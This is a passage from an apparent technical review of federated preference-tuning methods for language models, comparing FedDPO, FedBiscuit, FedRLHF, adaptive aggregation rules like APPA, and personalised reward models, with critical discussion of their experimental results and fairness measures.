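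Protecting the worst-off group can give users a reason to exaggerate. In an example from the paper, labellers report probabilities for two answers instead of choosing one. One labeller reports 60 and 40 per cent, and all the others report 20 and 80. The minimum rule takes the lowest figure for each answer, 20 and 40, and rescales them to 33 and 67 per cent. If the first labeller instead reports about 87 and 13 per cent, the result becomes 60 and 40, that labeller's true preference.

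Park and colleagues show that a suitable charge can make honest reporting each labeller's best strategy. Each labeller pays according to how far their report moves the result from what would suit the others best. The proof assumes that people judge an outcome by adding this charge to their distance from the collective answer. A federated system would also need a way to charge its users, which existing RLHF pipelines generally lack.

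## Experiments that train one model for all users

Most experiments with federated preference tuning produce a single model that all clients share. They mainly test whether the training improves the model's text, and only a few include clients with different preferences. The largest language models in these experiments have seven billion parameters.

### Federated DPO

In *OpenFedLLM*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced FedDPO, a version of federated DPO in which clients exchange only adapters. They preferred DPO to RLHF partly because it trains more stably, which matters when restarting a failed run involves every client.

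The researchers started from a seven-billion-parameter chat model that had learned to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones. They trained it on two public datasets, UltraFeedback for helpfulness and Anthropic's HH-RLHF for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They split each dataset among five clients, and two of the five trained in each of 100 rounds.

| Training | Conversation score (MT-Bench, out of 10) after UltraFeedback | Harmful requests refused (AdvBench) after HH-RLHF |
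|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 4.05 | 15.6% |
| One client alone | 4.35 | 31.4% |
| FedAvg | 4.52 | 39.0% |
| FedProx | 4.46 | 19.2% |
| SCAFFOLD | 4.16 | 44.8% |

FedAvg beat training on one client's data in every test. FedProx and SCAFFOLD, two variants that try to reduce client drift, had mixed results. FedProx penalises clients for moving away from the global model, and Ye and colleagues suggest that this penalty may have slowed learning.

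Because the split was random, all five clients held roughly the same mix of preferences. The gain over local training therefore reflects the larger amount of data, and the experiment did not test how FedDPO handles disagreement between clients. Ye and colleagues describe handling clients with different cultural and ethical values as an open problem, and suggest training a separate model for each group of similar clients.

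Later work used data from real users. *FedLLM-Bench* (2024) provides datasets divided by user ID, with 38 to 747 clients, and one dataset contains users' own preference labels. In *Federated Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Spadea and Seneviratne (2025) treated each user of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, as a client, and trained Alpaca, a seven-billion-parameter model, on the users' conversations. They compared DPO with Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which needs only a "good" or "bad" label for a single reply. KTO scored higher on all three benchmarks under all seven aggregation methods.

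They also shuffled the labelled replies among the clients at random, keeping the number per client the same. With FedAvg, the conversation score hardly changed, from 8.14 to 8.11 out of 10, even though the clients no longer held their own judgements. This is to be expected of a single global model, since the pooled labels stayed the same. So one can't tell from a good benchmark score whether the model suits the users who trained it.

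### FedBis: one selector for all clients

FedBis, the basic method of Wu and colleagues, is the selector design described earlier. The clients train one shared binary selector, and the server uses its choices to tune the policy with DPO. Each client is meant to collect preference pairs by asking a language model questions and marking the better of two replies. On the server, the policy writes several replies to each prompt and the selector picks the better reply in every possible pair, so four replies give six pairs.

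The experiments used existing datasets in place of clients' own conversations. The summarization data contained 92,858 comparisons of Reddit post summaries, made by 53 annotators, and the question-answering data contained 260,814 comparisons, divided among 200 simulated clients. The question-answering labels came from likes on Reddit, so even a single client's data reflected many people's judgements.

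One annotator had labelled 12,985 pairs and another only a single pair. If the server weights clients by how much data they have, the first annotator has 14 per cent of the total weight, over seven times an equal share.

The researchers' standards also entered the training through the selector's instructions, which were to choose the "more precise and concise" summary and, for answers, a reply that was "precise, concise, and casual". The selector starts from these criteria, though training on the clients' labels can move it away from them.

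### FedBiscuit: several selectors and a majority vote

FedBiscuit replaces the single selector with an odd number of them, three or five in the experiments. Wu and colleagues made this change so that clients with similar preferences could train a selector together, and because the errors of several selectors should be harder for a policy to exploit than the errors of one.

Each selector first goes through 50 rounds of ordinary federated training with randomly chosen clients, which makes the selectors slightly different. Every client then measures how well each selector predicts a held-back part of its own data and reports the losses to the server. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss.

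If too many clients choose the same selector, the server moves some of them to their next-best option until the clusters are equal in size, give or take one client. Each cluster then trains its own selector, and the server repeats the grouping every 50 or 100 rounds. When the server labels new pairs of replies, it marks the reply that most selectors pick as the better one.

#### How the vote treats a minority

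Kim and colleagues point out that clustering avoids averaging over conflicting objectives. In FedBiscuit, however, the objectives conflict again when the selectors vote. *Global Federated Learning Strategies for Building Efficient Personalized Models* (2026) describes the selectors as a voting committee for a single language model, which cannot satisfy all clients when their preferences conflict.

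Suppose 99 clients form three clusters of 33, and 30 of the clients consistently prefer blunt replies while the rest prefer warm ones. Even if all 30 are in the same cluster and its selector learns their preference well, the other two selectors outvote it on every pair of replies. A single selector trained on everyone's labels would also choose the warm reply each time, so the minority gains nothing from having its own cluster.

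The winning reply is not always the one that most clients favour, although Wu and colleagues describe it that way. Suppose that on one pair, 17 clients in the first cluster and 17 in the second prefer reply A, while everyone in the third prefers reply B. If each selector follows the majority of its cluster, A wins by two votes to one, although only 34 of the 99 clients prefer it. This can happen because the server groups clients by their average loss over many pairs, so members of a cluster can still disagree about any one pair.

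### Results for summaries and questions

To evaluate summaries, Wu and colleagues used Auto-J, a language model trained to evaluate text. They measured how often Auto-J rated the policy's summary above one written by a person, on 6,553 Reddit posts. They built selectors on three different models and used each selector to tune two policies, Gemma-2B and LLaMA-2-7B.

| Selector | Method | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
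|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 67.3% | 76.8% |
| None | FedDPO | 49.0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen-2 (0.5 billion parameters) | FedBis | 86.7% | 89.6% |
| | FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | 78.5% | 83.3% |
| | FedBiscuit, 5 selectors | 74.0% | 82.0% |
| Gemma (2 billion) | FedBis | 77.3% | 86.2% |
| | FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | 83.8% | 91.3% |
| | FedBiscuit, 5 selectors | 83.1% | 89.9% |
| LLaMA-2 (7 billion) | FedBis | 82.6% | 91.9% |
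| | FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | 81.9% | 90.8% |
| | FedBiscuit, 5 selectors | 79.3% | 90.5% |

Both methods beat the starting model with every selector. FedDPO made Gemma-2B much worse and hardly changed LLaMA-2-7B. Wu and colleagues think this is because FedDPO trains directly on the clients' pairs, whose replies differ from anything the policy would write, whereas FedBis trains the policy on its own replies. If so, FedBis beat FedDPO at least partly because of the text it was trained on, and the result does not show that FedBis represents the clients' preferences better.

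#### Why clustering often made summaries worse

FedBis beat FedBiscuit with two of the three selectors. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the annotators' consensus meetings, which left little disagreement for the clusters to capture.

The amount of training could also explain the gap. Five clients took part in each of 500 rounds, for a total of 2,500 local training runs. FedBis used all of these runs to train one selector, while FedBiscuit divided them among several, so each received about 830 runs when there were three selectors and 500 when there were five. With the Qwen selector, the win rate for Gemma-2B fell from 87 per cent under FedBis to 78 per cent with three selectors and 74 per cent with five.

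Neither explanation accounts for the results with the Gemma selector. FedBiscuit did better with that selector on both policies, although the annotators and their labels were the same. The size of the selector doesn't explain the pattern either. In another test with Gemma-2B as the policy, replacing the Qwen selector with a selector three times as large lowered FedBis from 87 to 82 per cent but slightly improved FedBiscuit.

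For questions, GPT-4 Turbo judged the policy's answers to 805 instructions against GPT-4's. The policy's win rates, adjusted for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers, were low throughout.

| Method | Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| FedDPO | 3.3% | 5.0% |
| FedBis (best result) | 4.6% | 5.3% |
| FedBiscuit (best result) | 4.1% | 5.6% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that FedBiscuit is the better method for question answering, where clients differ more, but the evidence is weak. FedBis had the best result for Gemma-2B, and FedBiscuit's lead for LLaMA-2-7B was about as large as the uncertainty reported for each figure (roughly 0.3 percentage points).

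#### AI judges in place of the clients

In both tasks, another AI model, not the clients, judged which text was better. Auto-J rated even the untuned Gemma-2B's summaries above the human ones 67 per cent of the time. The Reddit users may have written poor summaries, or Auto-J may be biased towards the way language models write.

The win rates are therefore evidence that the training produces text that AI judges prefer, but they don't show whose preferences the policy satisfies. The win rate could have been just as high if the 53 annotators had split into two camps and the policy had followed only one. A more direct test would hold back some of each annotator's comparisons and report, separately for each person, how often the final policy ranks the two summaries as they did. This would show whether the policy matches some annotators' preferences less often than others'.

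### A later test with conflicting aims

Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, reran FedDPO and FedBiscuit with clients with different aims. Half of the clients held only HH-RLHF comparisons about helpfulness, and the other half held only comparisons about harmlessness. GPT-4o judged the tuned model's replies against those of a fixed baseline model, so a win rate of 50 per cent means no improvement over the baseline.

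With ten clients and Gemma-2B, FedBiscuit won 52 per cent of comparisons with the baseline on helpfulness and 82 per cent on harmlessness. With 100 clients, who each had less data, the figures fell to 43 and 76 per cent, so the model was less helpful than the baseline even though half of the clients had asked for helpfulness. FedDPO's results were within 2.3 percentage points of FedBiscuit's in every setting, so the large advantage that Wu and colleagues had found for summaries did not appear.

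Koo and colleagues also varied the share of clients in each group. These are FedBiscuit's win rates with ten clients and the small Qwen-2 model:

| Clients with helpfulness labels | Win rate on helpfulness | Win rate on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 51.2% | 70.2% |
| 70% | 49.1% | 72.1% |
| 50% | 48.9% | 75.1% |
| 30% | 45.3% | 75.5% |
| 20% | 44.2% | 78.2% |

The model moved towards whichever group was larger, as the theory of averaging predicts, but the shift was modest. Even when 80 per cent of clients held helpfulness labels, the model improved far more on harmlessness, possibly because the starting model had more room to improve on harmlessness.

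The two groups also labelled different kinds of conversation, so most of the conflict was between general aims rather than opposite labels on the same pair. Koo and colleagues ran FedDPO and FedBiscuit as baselines for their own personalised method, and researchers often tune baselines less carefully than the method they propose.

*Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (2026) raises similar concerns about models that process both images and text. It criticises existing federated preference methods for their high resource demands and their sensitivity to differences between clients.

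### FedRLHF: feedback as part of the reward

In FedRLHF, the clients train the policy themselves by reinforcement learning. Fan and colleagues give client k the reward

R_k(s, a) = R_k⁰(s, a) + λ H_k(s, a).

Here s is the current situation, such as the text written so far, and a is the next action, such as adding a word. R⁰ is the reward for doing the task well, H is the user's feedback, and λ sets how much the feedback counts. Training aims to maximise J(θ), the average across clients of the total reward each can expect. The server weights all clients equally, and later rewards count for less.

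Unlike a preference pair, H can record how strongly someone feels. If the users of the college chatbot in the earlier example reported their gains and losses as feedback, the policy would learn to mention the grant. But the theory requires a limit on the size of the feedback. With a limit of 1, the minority's gain of 10 counts as only 1, the average becomes −0.8 + 0.2 = −0.6, and the policy would again learn not to mention the grant, as the majority prefers.

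#### The convergence guarantee

Fan and colleagues prove that the average policy over T rounds with K clients falls short of the best possible J by at most

(L/μT) · [J(θ*) − J(θ₀)] + (G² + σ²)/(2μK) + (L/μ) · λH_max.

L limits how quickly the gradients change, G limits their size, σ² limits their noise, and H_max limits the feedback. μ comes from the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, which requires 2μ[J(θ*) − J(θ)] ≤ ‖∇J(θ)‖² for every policy. Any policy with a zero gradient is then already the best one, so training cannot get stuck at a worse policy. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is a strong assumption for reinforcement learning.

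More rounds shrink the first term and more clients shrink the second, but the third remains. In the third term, feedback counts as error, even though J already includes feedback in the reward, so the guarantee weakens as users gain influence. The proof guarantees a policy within ε of the best only if λH_max is at most με/(3L). With L/μ = 10 and ε = 0.1, feedback could change the reward by at most about 0.003 per step.

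The proof also drops a term for client drift on the grounds that the learning rate is small. But it then sets the learning rate so that its product with the number of local steps is 1/L, which need not be small. The dropped term does not shrink as more clients join. Jiang's analysis of federated DPO does keep a term for the differences between clients.

#### Personalisation and shared performance

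Clients' policies move away from the global one during local training. Fan and colleagues measure this with a personalisation score P_k, the average KL divergence between client k's policy π_k and the global policy. They prove that

J_g ≥ average of J_k⁰(π_k) − C · average of √P_k, with C = 2√2 · R_max/(1 − γ)².

J_g is the global policy's average task reward, J_k⁰(π_k) is the task reward that client k's own policy earns, R_max is the largest possible total reward per step, and γ is the factor that discounts later rewards. If the clients' policies do well and stay close to the global one, the global policy must also do well.

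The bound quickly becomes uninformative. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, C is about 283, while the total task reward lies between −10 and 10. If all clients have the same score, the bound excludes nothing once P_k exceeds 0.005, which is a very small difference between two policies.

Neither quantity measures whether users are satisfied. J_g leaves out their feedback, and P_k would also be high if a client's policy had changed at random. According to a further theorem, personalisation increases in proportion to λ² and global performance falls in proportion to λ. The proof gives only upper limits on these changes, so the actual effects could be much smaller.

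#### Film ratings and generated reviews

In the first experiment, the clients were ten users of the film-rating site MovieLens, and the model predicted whether each user would give a film at least four stars. A program simulated the feedback by comparing the predictions with the users' real ratings, after adding some noise. Over five rounds, average accuracy rose from 63 to 78 per cent.

The improvement was uneven across users. Fan and colleagues measured the correlation between the model's ranking of films and each user's own, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. In the last round, it was 0.61 for one user and only 0.06 for another, so average accuracy can rise even when the model hardly works for some users. The model also received each user's ID as an input, so it could learn different predictions for different people. It would be harder to make a shared chatbot without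 such an input serve users with opposite tastes.

The second experiment used GPT-2, a language model with about 125 million parameters, to write film reviews. Five clients each had about 10,000 reviews from IMDb. A sentiment classifier stood in for the users by rewarding positive reviews, and a second reward encouraged fluent text. The weight on sentiment ranged from 0.1 for the first client to 0.9 for the last.

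Average reward rose from about 0.52 to 0.68 over five rounds, and after roughly 1,500 samples it exceeded the average reward of a model trained centrally on all the data. This comparison comes from a single run. The client with a sentiment weight of 0.9 gained the most in sentiment but lost some fluency, while fluency stayed stable for the client with a weight of 0.1.

These clients differed only in how much weight they gave to positivity. None preferred negative reviews, so the averaged policy did not have to combine opposite preferences.

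## Experiments that change how much each group counts

When clients return only scores, the server can raise or lower a group's influence by changing one formula. Srewa and colleagues tested this in experiments where the clients were countries or US demographic groups and the policy predicted their answers to survey questions. They compared simple rules, such as the average and the minimum, with an adaptive rule that gives more weight to groups with low past scores.

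### Predicting a group's answers

No survey covers every question in every country, so a group's answers to the remaining questions have to be estimated. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) trained a small transformer to do this. Given some survey questions and the share of the group that chose each option, it predicts the shares for other questions. A larger language model, Alpaca-7B, first converts each question and option into a vector. The transformer infers a group's opinions from the example questions and shares alone, so it can also make predictions for groups that weren't in its training data. Adding a description of the group made the predictions slightly worse.

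Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 22 US groups and, to save computation, on 14 of the 138 countries in an international dataset. Their score is 1 minus a distance between the predicted and actual shares of a group choosing each answer, so a perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions for groups left out of training scored 0.92 to 0.95 on the US data and 0.80 to 0.82 on the international data, but these ranges aren't directly comparable because the two datasets use different distances. An international score of 0.80 allows large errors. For example, if 73 per cent of a country chose one of two options, a prediction of 50/50 would score about 0.80.

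In *PluralLLM*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) trained the same transformer by federated averaging, with countries as clients. They used 60 per cent of the 14 countries for training and the rest for testing, or about eight and six. As in ordinary federated averaging, countries with more data count for more.

In federated training, the loss came close to its final value after 634 rounds, compared with 1,180 epochs (passes through the data) in centralised training. Srewa and colleagues describe this as 46 per cent faster convergence. But each client trained for six epochs per round, or about 3,800 epochs in total. That is more than three times as many as centralised training needed, so the federated version took more computation.

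On the test countries, the federated predictor's alignment score was about 4 per cent higher than the centralised predictor's, averaged over four runs. Scores varied across countries by about the same amount for both predictors. The extra local training may explain part of the improvement.

### Weights that follow past scores

In the experiments that train a policy, PluralLLM no longer changes. Each group scores the policy's forecast against PluralLLM's prediction, and the server combines these scores into a single reward.

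The adaptive rule keeps a running record h_g of how well the policy has served group g. After each batch of questions, the server updates it with the group's mean score in that batch, r̄_g:

h_g ← 0.8 · h_g + 0.2 · r̄_g.

In the next batch, each group gets a weight that is larger the lower its record is:

α_g = exp((1 − h_g)/T) / Σ_k exp((1 − h_k)/T), with T = 0.1.

The reward for a forecast with scores r_1 to r_N is then

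R = ln[ (1/N) Σ exp(α_g r_g) ].

Suppose three groups have past scores of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The exponents (1 − h_g)/T are 2, 3 and 5, and the exponentials are 7.4, 20.1 and 148.4. Dividing each exponential by their sum gives the weights. The last column shows each group's share of influence on the reward R when the current scores equal the past ones. A group's influence is how much a small change in its score moves R.

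| Group | Past score | Weight α | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.11 | 9% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 88% |

The logarithm and exponentials make little difference here. The formula gives a reward of 0.194, while a weighted average of the scores, divided by the number of groups, gives 0.178. These are close because every product α_g r_g lies between 0 and 1, where the exponential function is roughly linear. The protection for weak groups comes from the weights, since with equal weights the formula would slightly favour the groups with the highest scores, as Park and colleagues' rule does when its α is positive.

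In this example, dividing by the number of groups makes the reward about a third of the weighted average, so the drift penalty counts for more than it would under plain averaging. Srewa and colleagues rescale the rewards within each batch, but this removes the difference only if they do it before applying the penalty. The adaptive rule and plain averaging may therefore differ in more than how they weight the groups.

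The server uses the adaptive weights only when the groups' scores differ enough, as measured by a fairness index. For each forecast, it calculates the coefficient of variation (CoV) of the groups' scores, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. The fairness index is the average of 1/(1 + CoV²) over all forecasts in the batch, and equals 1 when all groups give the same score. If the index is above a threshold, the server takes the plain average instead. In the example, the index is 0.97.

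### Four rules on one model

In 2025, Srewa and colleagues compared the adaptive rule, the average, the minimum and the maximum by training Gemma-2-2B with each, using the Pew surveys. They repeated the training with several ways of scoring a forecast.

Several rules gave almost identical results. One of the scores was the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the forecast shares would have to move between options to match the predicted ones. When the server trained on this score, the average distance was 0.05 under the adaptive, minimum and average rules and 0.03 under the maximum rule. For the worst-served country, it was 0.06 under the first three rules and 0.07 under the maximum rule.

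The adaptive rule and plain averaging matched on nearly every measure in this test, and again when the reward was cosine similarity. This is probably because the server switched to plain averaging whenever the fairness index reached 0.9. The index was already 0.98 for the Wasserstein distance and 0.97 for cosine similarity before any reinforcement learning, so the adaptive weights may never have been used.

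It is also unclear how the minimum rule worked with the Wasserstein reward. Srewa and colleagues define that reward as a distance, so a lower value means a better forecast. If the server applied the rule to the distances as defined, the minimum would belong to the best-served country rather than the worst-served one. In the 2026 study they subtract the distance from 1, which avoids the problem.

The rules differed more when the policy had to rank the answer options from most to least popular. The Borda score used here gives credit for each option in exactly the right position, with more credit for the top positions. For four options, a random ranking scores 0.25 on average. These are the results when the server trained on that score:

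| Rule | Fairness index | Average score | Worst country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |

The adaptive rule had the highest average and the highest fairness index, but plain averaging did slightly better for the worst-served country. The minimum rule, which is meant to protect that country, came last on all three measures. The differences for the worst-served country are small, and the results include no estimate of how much they would vary if training were repeated. Srewa and colleagues note that the Pew data may make it relatively easy to satisfy all countries at once, and suggest tests where preferences conflict more.

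### APPA on three models and two surveys

APPA, the 2026 version of the adaptive rule, raises the threshold for plain averaging from 0.9 to 0.99, so the server uses the adaptive weights for longer. Srewa and colleagues tested it on three small models, with countries as clients in one dataset and US demographic groups in the other. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned each model on the most common answer to each question across all groups. They trained on 80 per cent of the questions and tested on the rest.

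The table gives results for forecasting the share of each answer, with the average score first and the worst group's score second. Higher scores are better, but the scores for countries and US groups use different measures.

| Clients and model | Minimum | Average | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.834 / 0.808 | 0.839 / 0.812 | **0.861 / 0.843** |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.826 / 0.801 | 0.826 / 0.802 | **0.848 / 0.834** |
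| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.810 / 0.786 | 0.726 / 0.706 | **0.824 / 0.809** |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.858 / 0.828 | 0.860 / 0.823 | **0.872 / 0.842** |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.856 / 0.811 | 0.859 / 0.824 | **0.872 / 0.841** |

APPA was best in all five settings, usually by two to four per cent for the worst group. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B on the US groups, where the minimum rule averaged 0.823 and APPA only 0.780. Srewa and colleagues suggest that this model is too small to respond well to the adaptive weights.

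The largest gains came from the ranking task. This table shows the worst group's Borda score, including the score before fine-tuning.

| Clients and model | Original model | Minimum | Average | APPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.434 | 0.420 | 0.359 | **0.461** |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.351 | 0.431 | 0.417 | **0.487** |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.277 | 0.409 | 0.353 | **0.429** |
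| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.255 | 0.312 | 0.309 | **0.315** |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.231 | **0.294** | 0.270 | 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.218 | **0.237** | 0.210 | 0.230 |

The improvement of "up to 28%" that Srewa and colleagues report is for Gemma-2-2B on countries, where the worst country's score was 0.359 with averaging and 0.461 with APPA. The gap is partly due to averaging doing poorly, since it left the worst country below the original model's 0.434. APPA improved on the original model's score by 6 per cent. The initial fine-tuning on majority answers had lowered the score to 0.329, so much of the gain from reinforcement learning reversed that drop.

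For US groups, the minimum rule produced a higher worst-group score than APPA on two of the three models. With Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning on majority answers produced a slightly higher worst-group score (0.318) than any of the three rules.

#### How much the weights can explain

The weights depend on the differences between groups' scores, and the countries' scores were close from the start. After the initial fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B had an average score of 0.786 on the country forecasts, and the worst country scored 0.779. If the scores during training were similar, the formula would give that country only exp(0.007/0.1) ≈ 1.07 times the weight of a country with an average score. Even with the final scores, the ratio would be only 1.2.

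Such small differences in weight are unlikely to explain the whole gain over averaging. The rules also differed in the size of the reward relative to the drift penalty, and chance may have contributed, since each setting has only one reported result. For Qwen3-0.6B, averaging left the country forecasts no better than before reinforcement learning, while the minimum rule improved them considerably. Because the countries are so similar, the lack of improvement under averaging looks more like a failed training run than the majority outvoting a minority.

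The US groups are a better test because they differed more. After fine-tuning, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.835 on average and 0.714 for the lowest-scoring group, which would give that group 3.4 times the weight of an average one. With the US groups, APPA improved the lowest-scoring group's forecast by about 2 per cent compared with averaging.

Reweighting can also fail. *When More Parameters Hurt* (2026) tested a version of federated averaging that gives more weight to clients with poor results, on ten clients with very different data. It did not improve the worst client's accuracy, and stronger reweighting made the outcome worse. The task was classification and the server averaged parameters, so the result does not carry over directly to scores. But it shows that a larger weight helps a client only if the shared model can learn what that client needs.

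### Equal scores and good scores

The fairness index uses the same formula as Jain's index, which network engineers use to check whether users get equal shares of bandwidth. The formula divides by the mean, so it needs a scale with a natural zero, which bandwidth has but a forecast's score may not. If two groups score a forecast at 0.8 and 0.4 by cosine similarity, the index is 0.90. Between the two studies, Srewa and colleagues rescaled cosine similarity by adding 1 and halving the result. This changes the same two scores to 0.9 and 0.7 and raises the index to 0.98, although neither the forecast nor the groups' opinions have changed.

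The index also changes little when the scores are high. If one group scores 0.95 and another 0.75, the index still rounds to 0.99. It can therefore be as high as 0.97 or 0.99 even when the model serves the groups quite differently.

The index can rise even when results get worse for everyone. When Srewa and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on majority answers, the index for ranking rose slightly, from 0.827 to 0.831, while the average score fell from 0.461 to 0.339 and the worst country's score fell from 0.434 to 0.329. Philosophers call a change "levelling down" if it makes people more equal only by making some worse off. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that methods for equalising a model's performance across groups often level down, and that their designers rarely justify it.

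A server should not rely on the index alone when choosing between the minimum and the average. For Gemma-2-2B's country forecasts, the index was 0.9995 under the minimum rule and 0.9695 under averaging, but averaging gave both a higher average score and a higher worst-country score. The index was exactly 0.030 lower under averaging for each of the three models, which Srewa and colleagues do not explain. In their earlier study, the index was about 0.99 under both rules.

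### What a survey forecast measures

The policy has to predict which options "a typical group is more likely to choose". The prompts don't name a country, so the policy gives one forecast for all countries. Suppose 80 per cent of one country and 20 per cent of another agree with a statement. A forecast of 50/50 would score 0.93 for both countries on the measure used for the country forecasts (1 minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence, with base-2 logarithms). The fairness index would be a perfect 1, even though the forecast describes neither country.

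A high score on that measure also doesn't guarantee that the policy gets the majority view right. A forecast of 70/30 for a country split 30/70 would score 0.88, which is higher than APPA's average of 0.861 for Gemma-2-2B.

The target is also uncertain, because in both training and testing Srewa and colleagues compared the policy with PluralLLM's predictions instead of the groups' real answers. If the predictor is wrong about a country, a policy that repeats the error gets a high score. A more direct test would use the real answers, which exist for many of the questions, and report each country's result separately.

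When each group is one client, the average gives small countries as much influence as large ones. The US groups also overlap, so a white Republican man from the South contributes answers to four clients' predictions. Raising the weight of one group therefore changes the influence of people who also belong to others. No individual returns a score in either dataset. Zhao and colleagues point out that survey data may not fully represent a group. They also asked all their questions in English, which may affect the results for countries where people speak other languages.

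Forecasting opinions is also a different skill from acting on them, and even a model's statements about its own values are limited evidence of what it will do. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared answers to a values questionnaire with decisions in written scenarios. The average correlation was 0.32 for language models and 0.41 for people.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) notes that other studies have found that stated values predict behaviour in some settings. In its own experiments, however, other models' self-descriptions predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did. The survey experiments are one step further removed from behaviour, because the policy predicts other people's answers and does not describe itself. Srewa and colleagues propose studying longer, open-ended text in future work.

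### Sending each response to one client

The server can choose one client to judge each response instead of combining all the clients' scores. *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* introduces one such system, MoR (mixture of rewards), for models that answer questions about images. Each client trains a reward model on its own preference pairs. The clients then use federated averaging to train a small router network to identify which client's data a question and response came from.

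To train the policy, the server generates several responses to each question. The router picks one client to score each response, which takes less computation than having every client score it and averaging the results. The server also keeps adjusting the router during training, based on whether the policy's training objective improved after each choice. This could favour reward models whose scores are easy to raise over those most relevant to the question.

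Like the minimum rule, routing needs the clients' scores to be comparable, because the router may send two responses to the same question to different clients, and the policy then learns from the difference between their scores. Each client therefore subtracts its average score from each new score and divides by the standard deviation before returning the result. Without this step, accuracy on the clients' own types of question fell from 80 to 62 per cent.

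In the main experiment, one client held multiple-choice questions about diagrams, another held questions about books, maps and posters, and a third held questions about the positions of objects. The last column of the table also covers eight question types that no client had trained on.

| Method | Accuracy on clients' question types | Accuracy on all types |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.4% | 62.4% |
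| Average of the clients' scores | 62.7% | 61.1% |
| One reward model from federated averaging | 69.7% | 62.7% |
| Adaptive rule of Srewa and colleagues (2025) | 53.3% | 48.2% |
| MoR with a fixed router | 68.4% | 62.8% |
| MoR | **80.0%** | **70.1%** |

MoR improved on the original model for the clients' own types of question. Every other method made the model worse, as did MoR with a fixed router. The comparison is therefore less informative about the rules, since a well-tuned baseline should at least avoid damaging the model. The adaptive rule did much better in other settings. It was slightly ahead of MoR when the policy's training questions came from a different source than any client's data, possibly because it uses all clients' scores.

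The earlier *Replacing Parameters with Preferences* (February 2026) shows a case where averaging the clients' scores works badly. Its clients specialised in medical images, reading text in images, and detailed descriptions, and one had a much smaller and weaker reward model. An AI judge rated the trained policy's answers. For detailed descriptions, the policy was rated 4.97 with averaging and 7.73 with routing. For reading text, averaging was marginally ahead, at 8.76 to 8.73.

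In these experiments, the router mainly has to find a client with an accurate reward model, because the multiple-choice questions have correct answers. The May version of the work also describes a conflict of preferences, in which one client wants a full description of a driving scene and another wants a short warning about hazards. If both see the same image, the router can let only one of them score a given response, and the other has no influence on that score. Testing how the router handles such conflicts would require clients who label the same responses in opposite ways.

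## Experiments that give each user a personal model

If two clients want opposite replies to the same prompt, no aggregation rule can satisfy both with one model. Separate models can, but one person's labels are usually too few to train a model from scratch. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, clients that each trained an adapter alone reached only 58 per cent accuracy on new preference pairs after 80 steps, or about one pass through each client's data. Researchers therefore build each client's model from a part that all clients train together and a part that belongs only to that client.

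Kim and colleagues use the simplest split, in which the clients train a global reward model by federated averaging and each client then fine-tunes its own copy. In Jiang and Sarkar's pFedDPO, each client has a private adapter from the start. Koo and colleagues' FedVPA-GP gives all clients the same selector but feeds it a short vector that describes the user.

Two other methods were trained on pooled data, though their structure would suit federated training. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) gives each user a personal mixture of a few shared reward functions. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) splits each adapter into a shared matrix and a personal one.

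| Method | Trained together | Personal part | Where the personal part goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local fine-tuning | One adapter, averaged every round | The client's copy after fine-tuning | Stays on the device |
| pFedDPO | All weights of the base model | An adapter | Stays on the device |
| FedVPA-GP | The encoder and the selector's added weights | A vector of 32 numbers, and weights on other clients' vectors | The vector's mean and variance go to the server and other clients; the weights stay |
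| LoRe | The reward functions | One weight per reward function | Pooled training |
| Liu and colleagues | Matrix B of the adapter | Matrix W of the adapter | Pooled training |

### Fine-tuning an averaged reward model

Kim and colleagues tested local fine-tuning on clients with opposing preferences. They simulated 40 clients in four groups of ten, each of which preferred either elementary or PhD-level replies and either humorous or serious ones. The clients trained a model with half a billion parameters for 200 rounds. Five clients took part in each round, and each ran 30 local steps.

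The researchers compared three starting points for fine-tuning: the federated model, a single model trained on everyone's pooled data, and a separate central model for each true group. The third would be impossible in practice because a server would not have access to the groups.

| Starting point | Accuracy before fine-tuning | After ten local steps | Initially wrong answers that became right |
|---|---|---|---|
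| Pooled data | 50.5% | 52.2% | 21% |
| Separate model for each true group | 92.2% | 91.5% | 26% |
| Federated averaging | 50.4% | 93.5% | 92% |

Because opinion was evenly split on every pair of replies, any single model must average about 50 per cent accuracy across users before fine-tuning. The federated model was still biased, with accuracy of about 80 per cent for the group that liked PhD-level and humorous replies and about 20 per cent for the group with the opposite tastes. Ten steps of fine-tuning brought accuracy above 90 per cent for every group.

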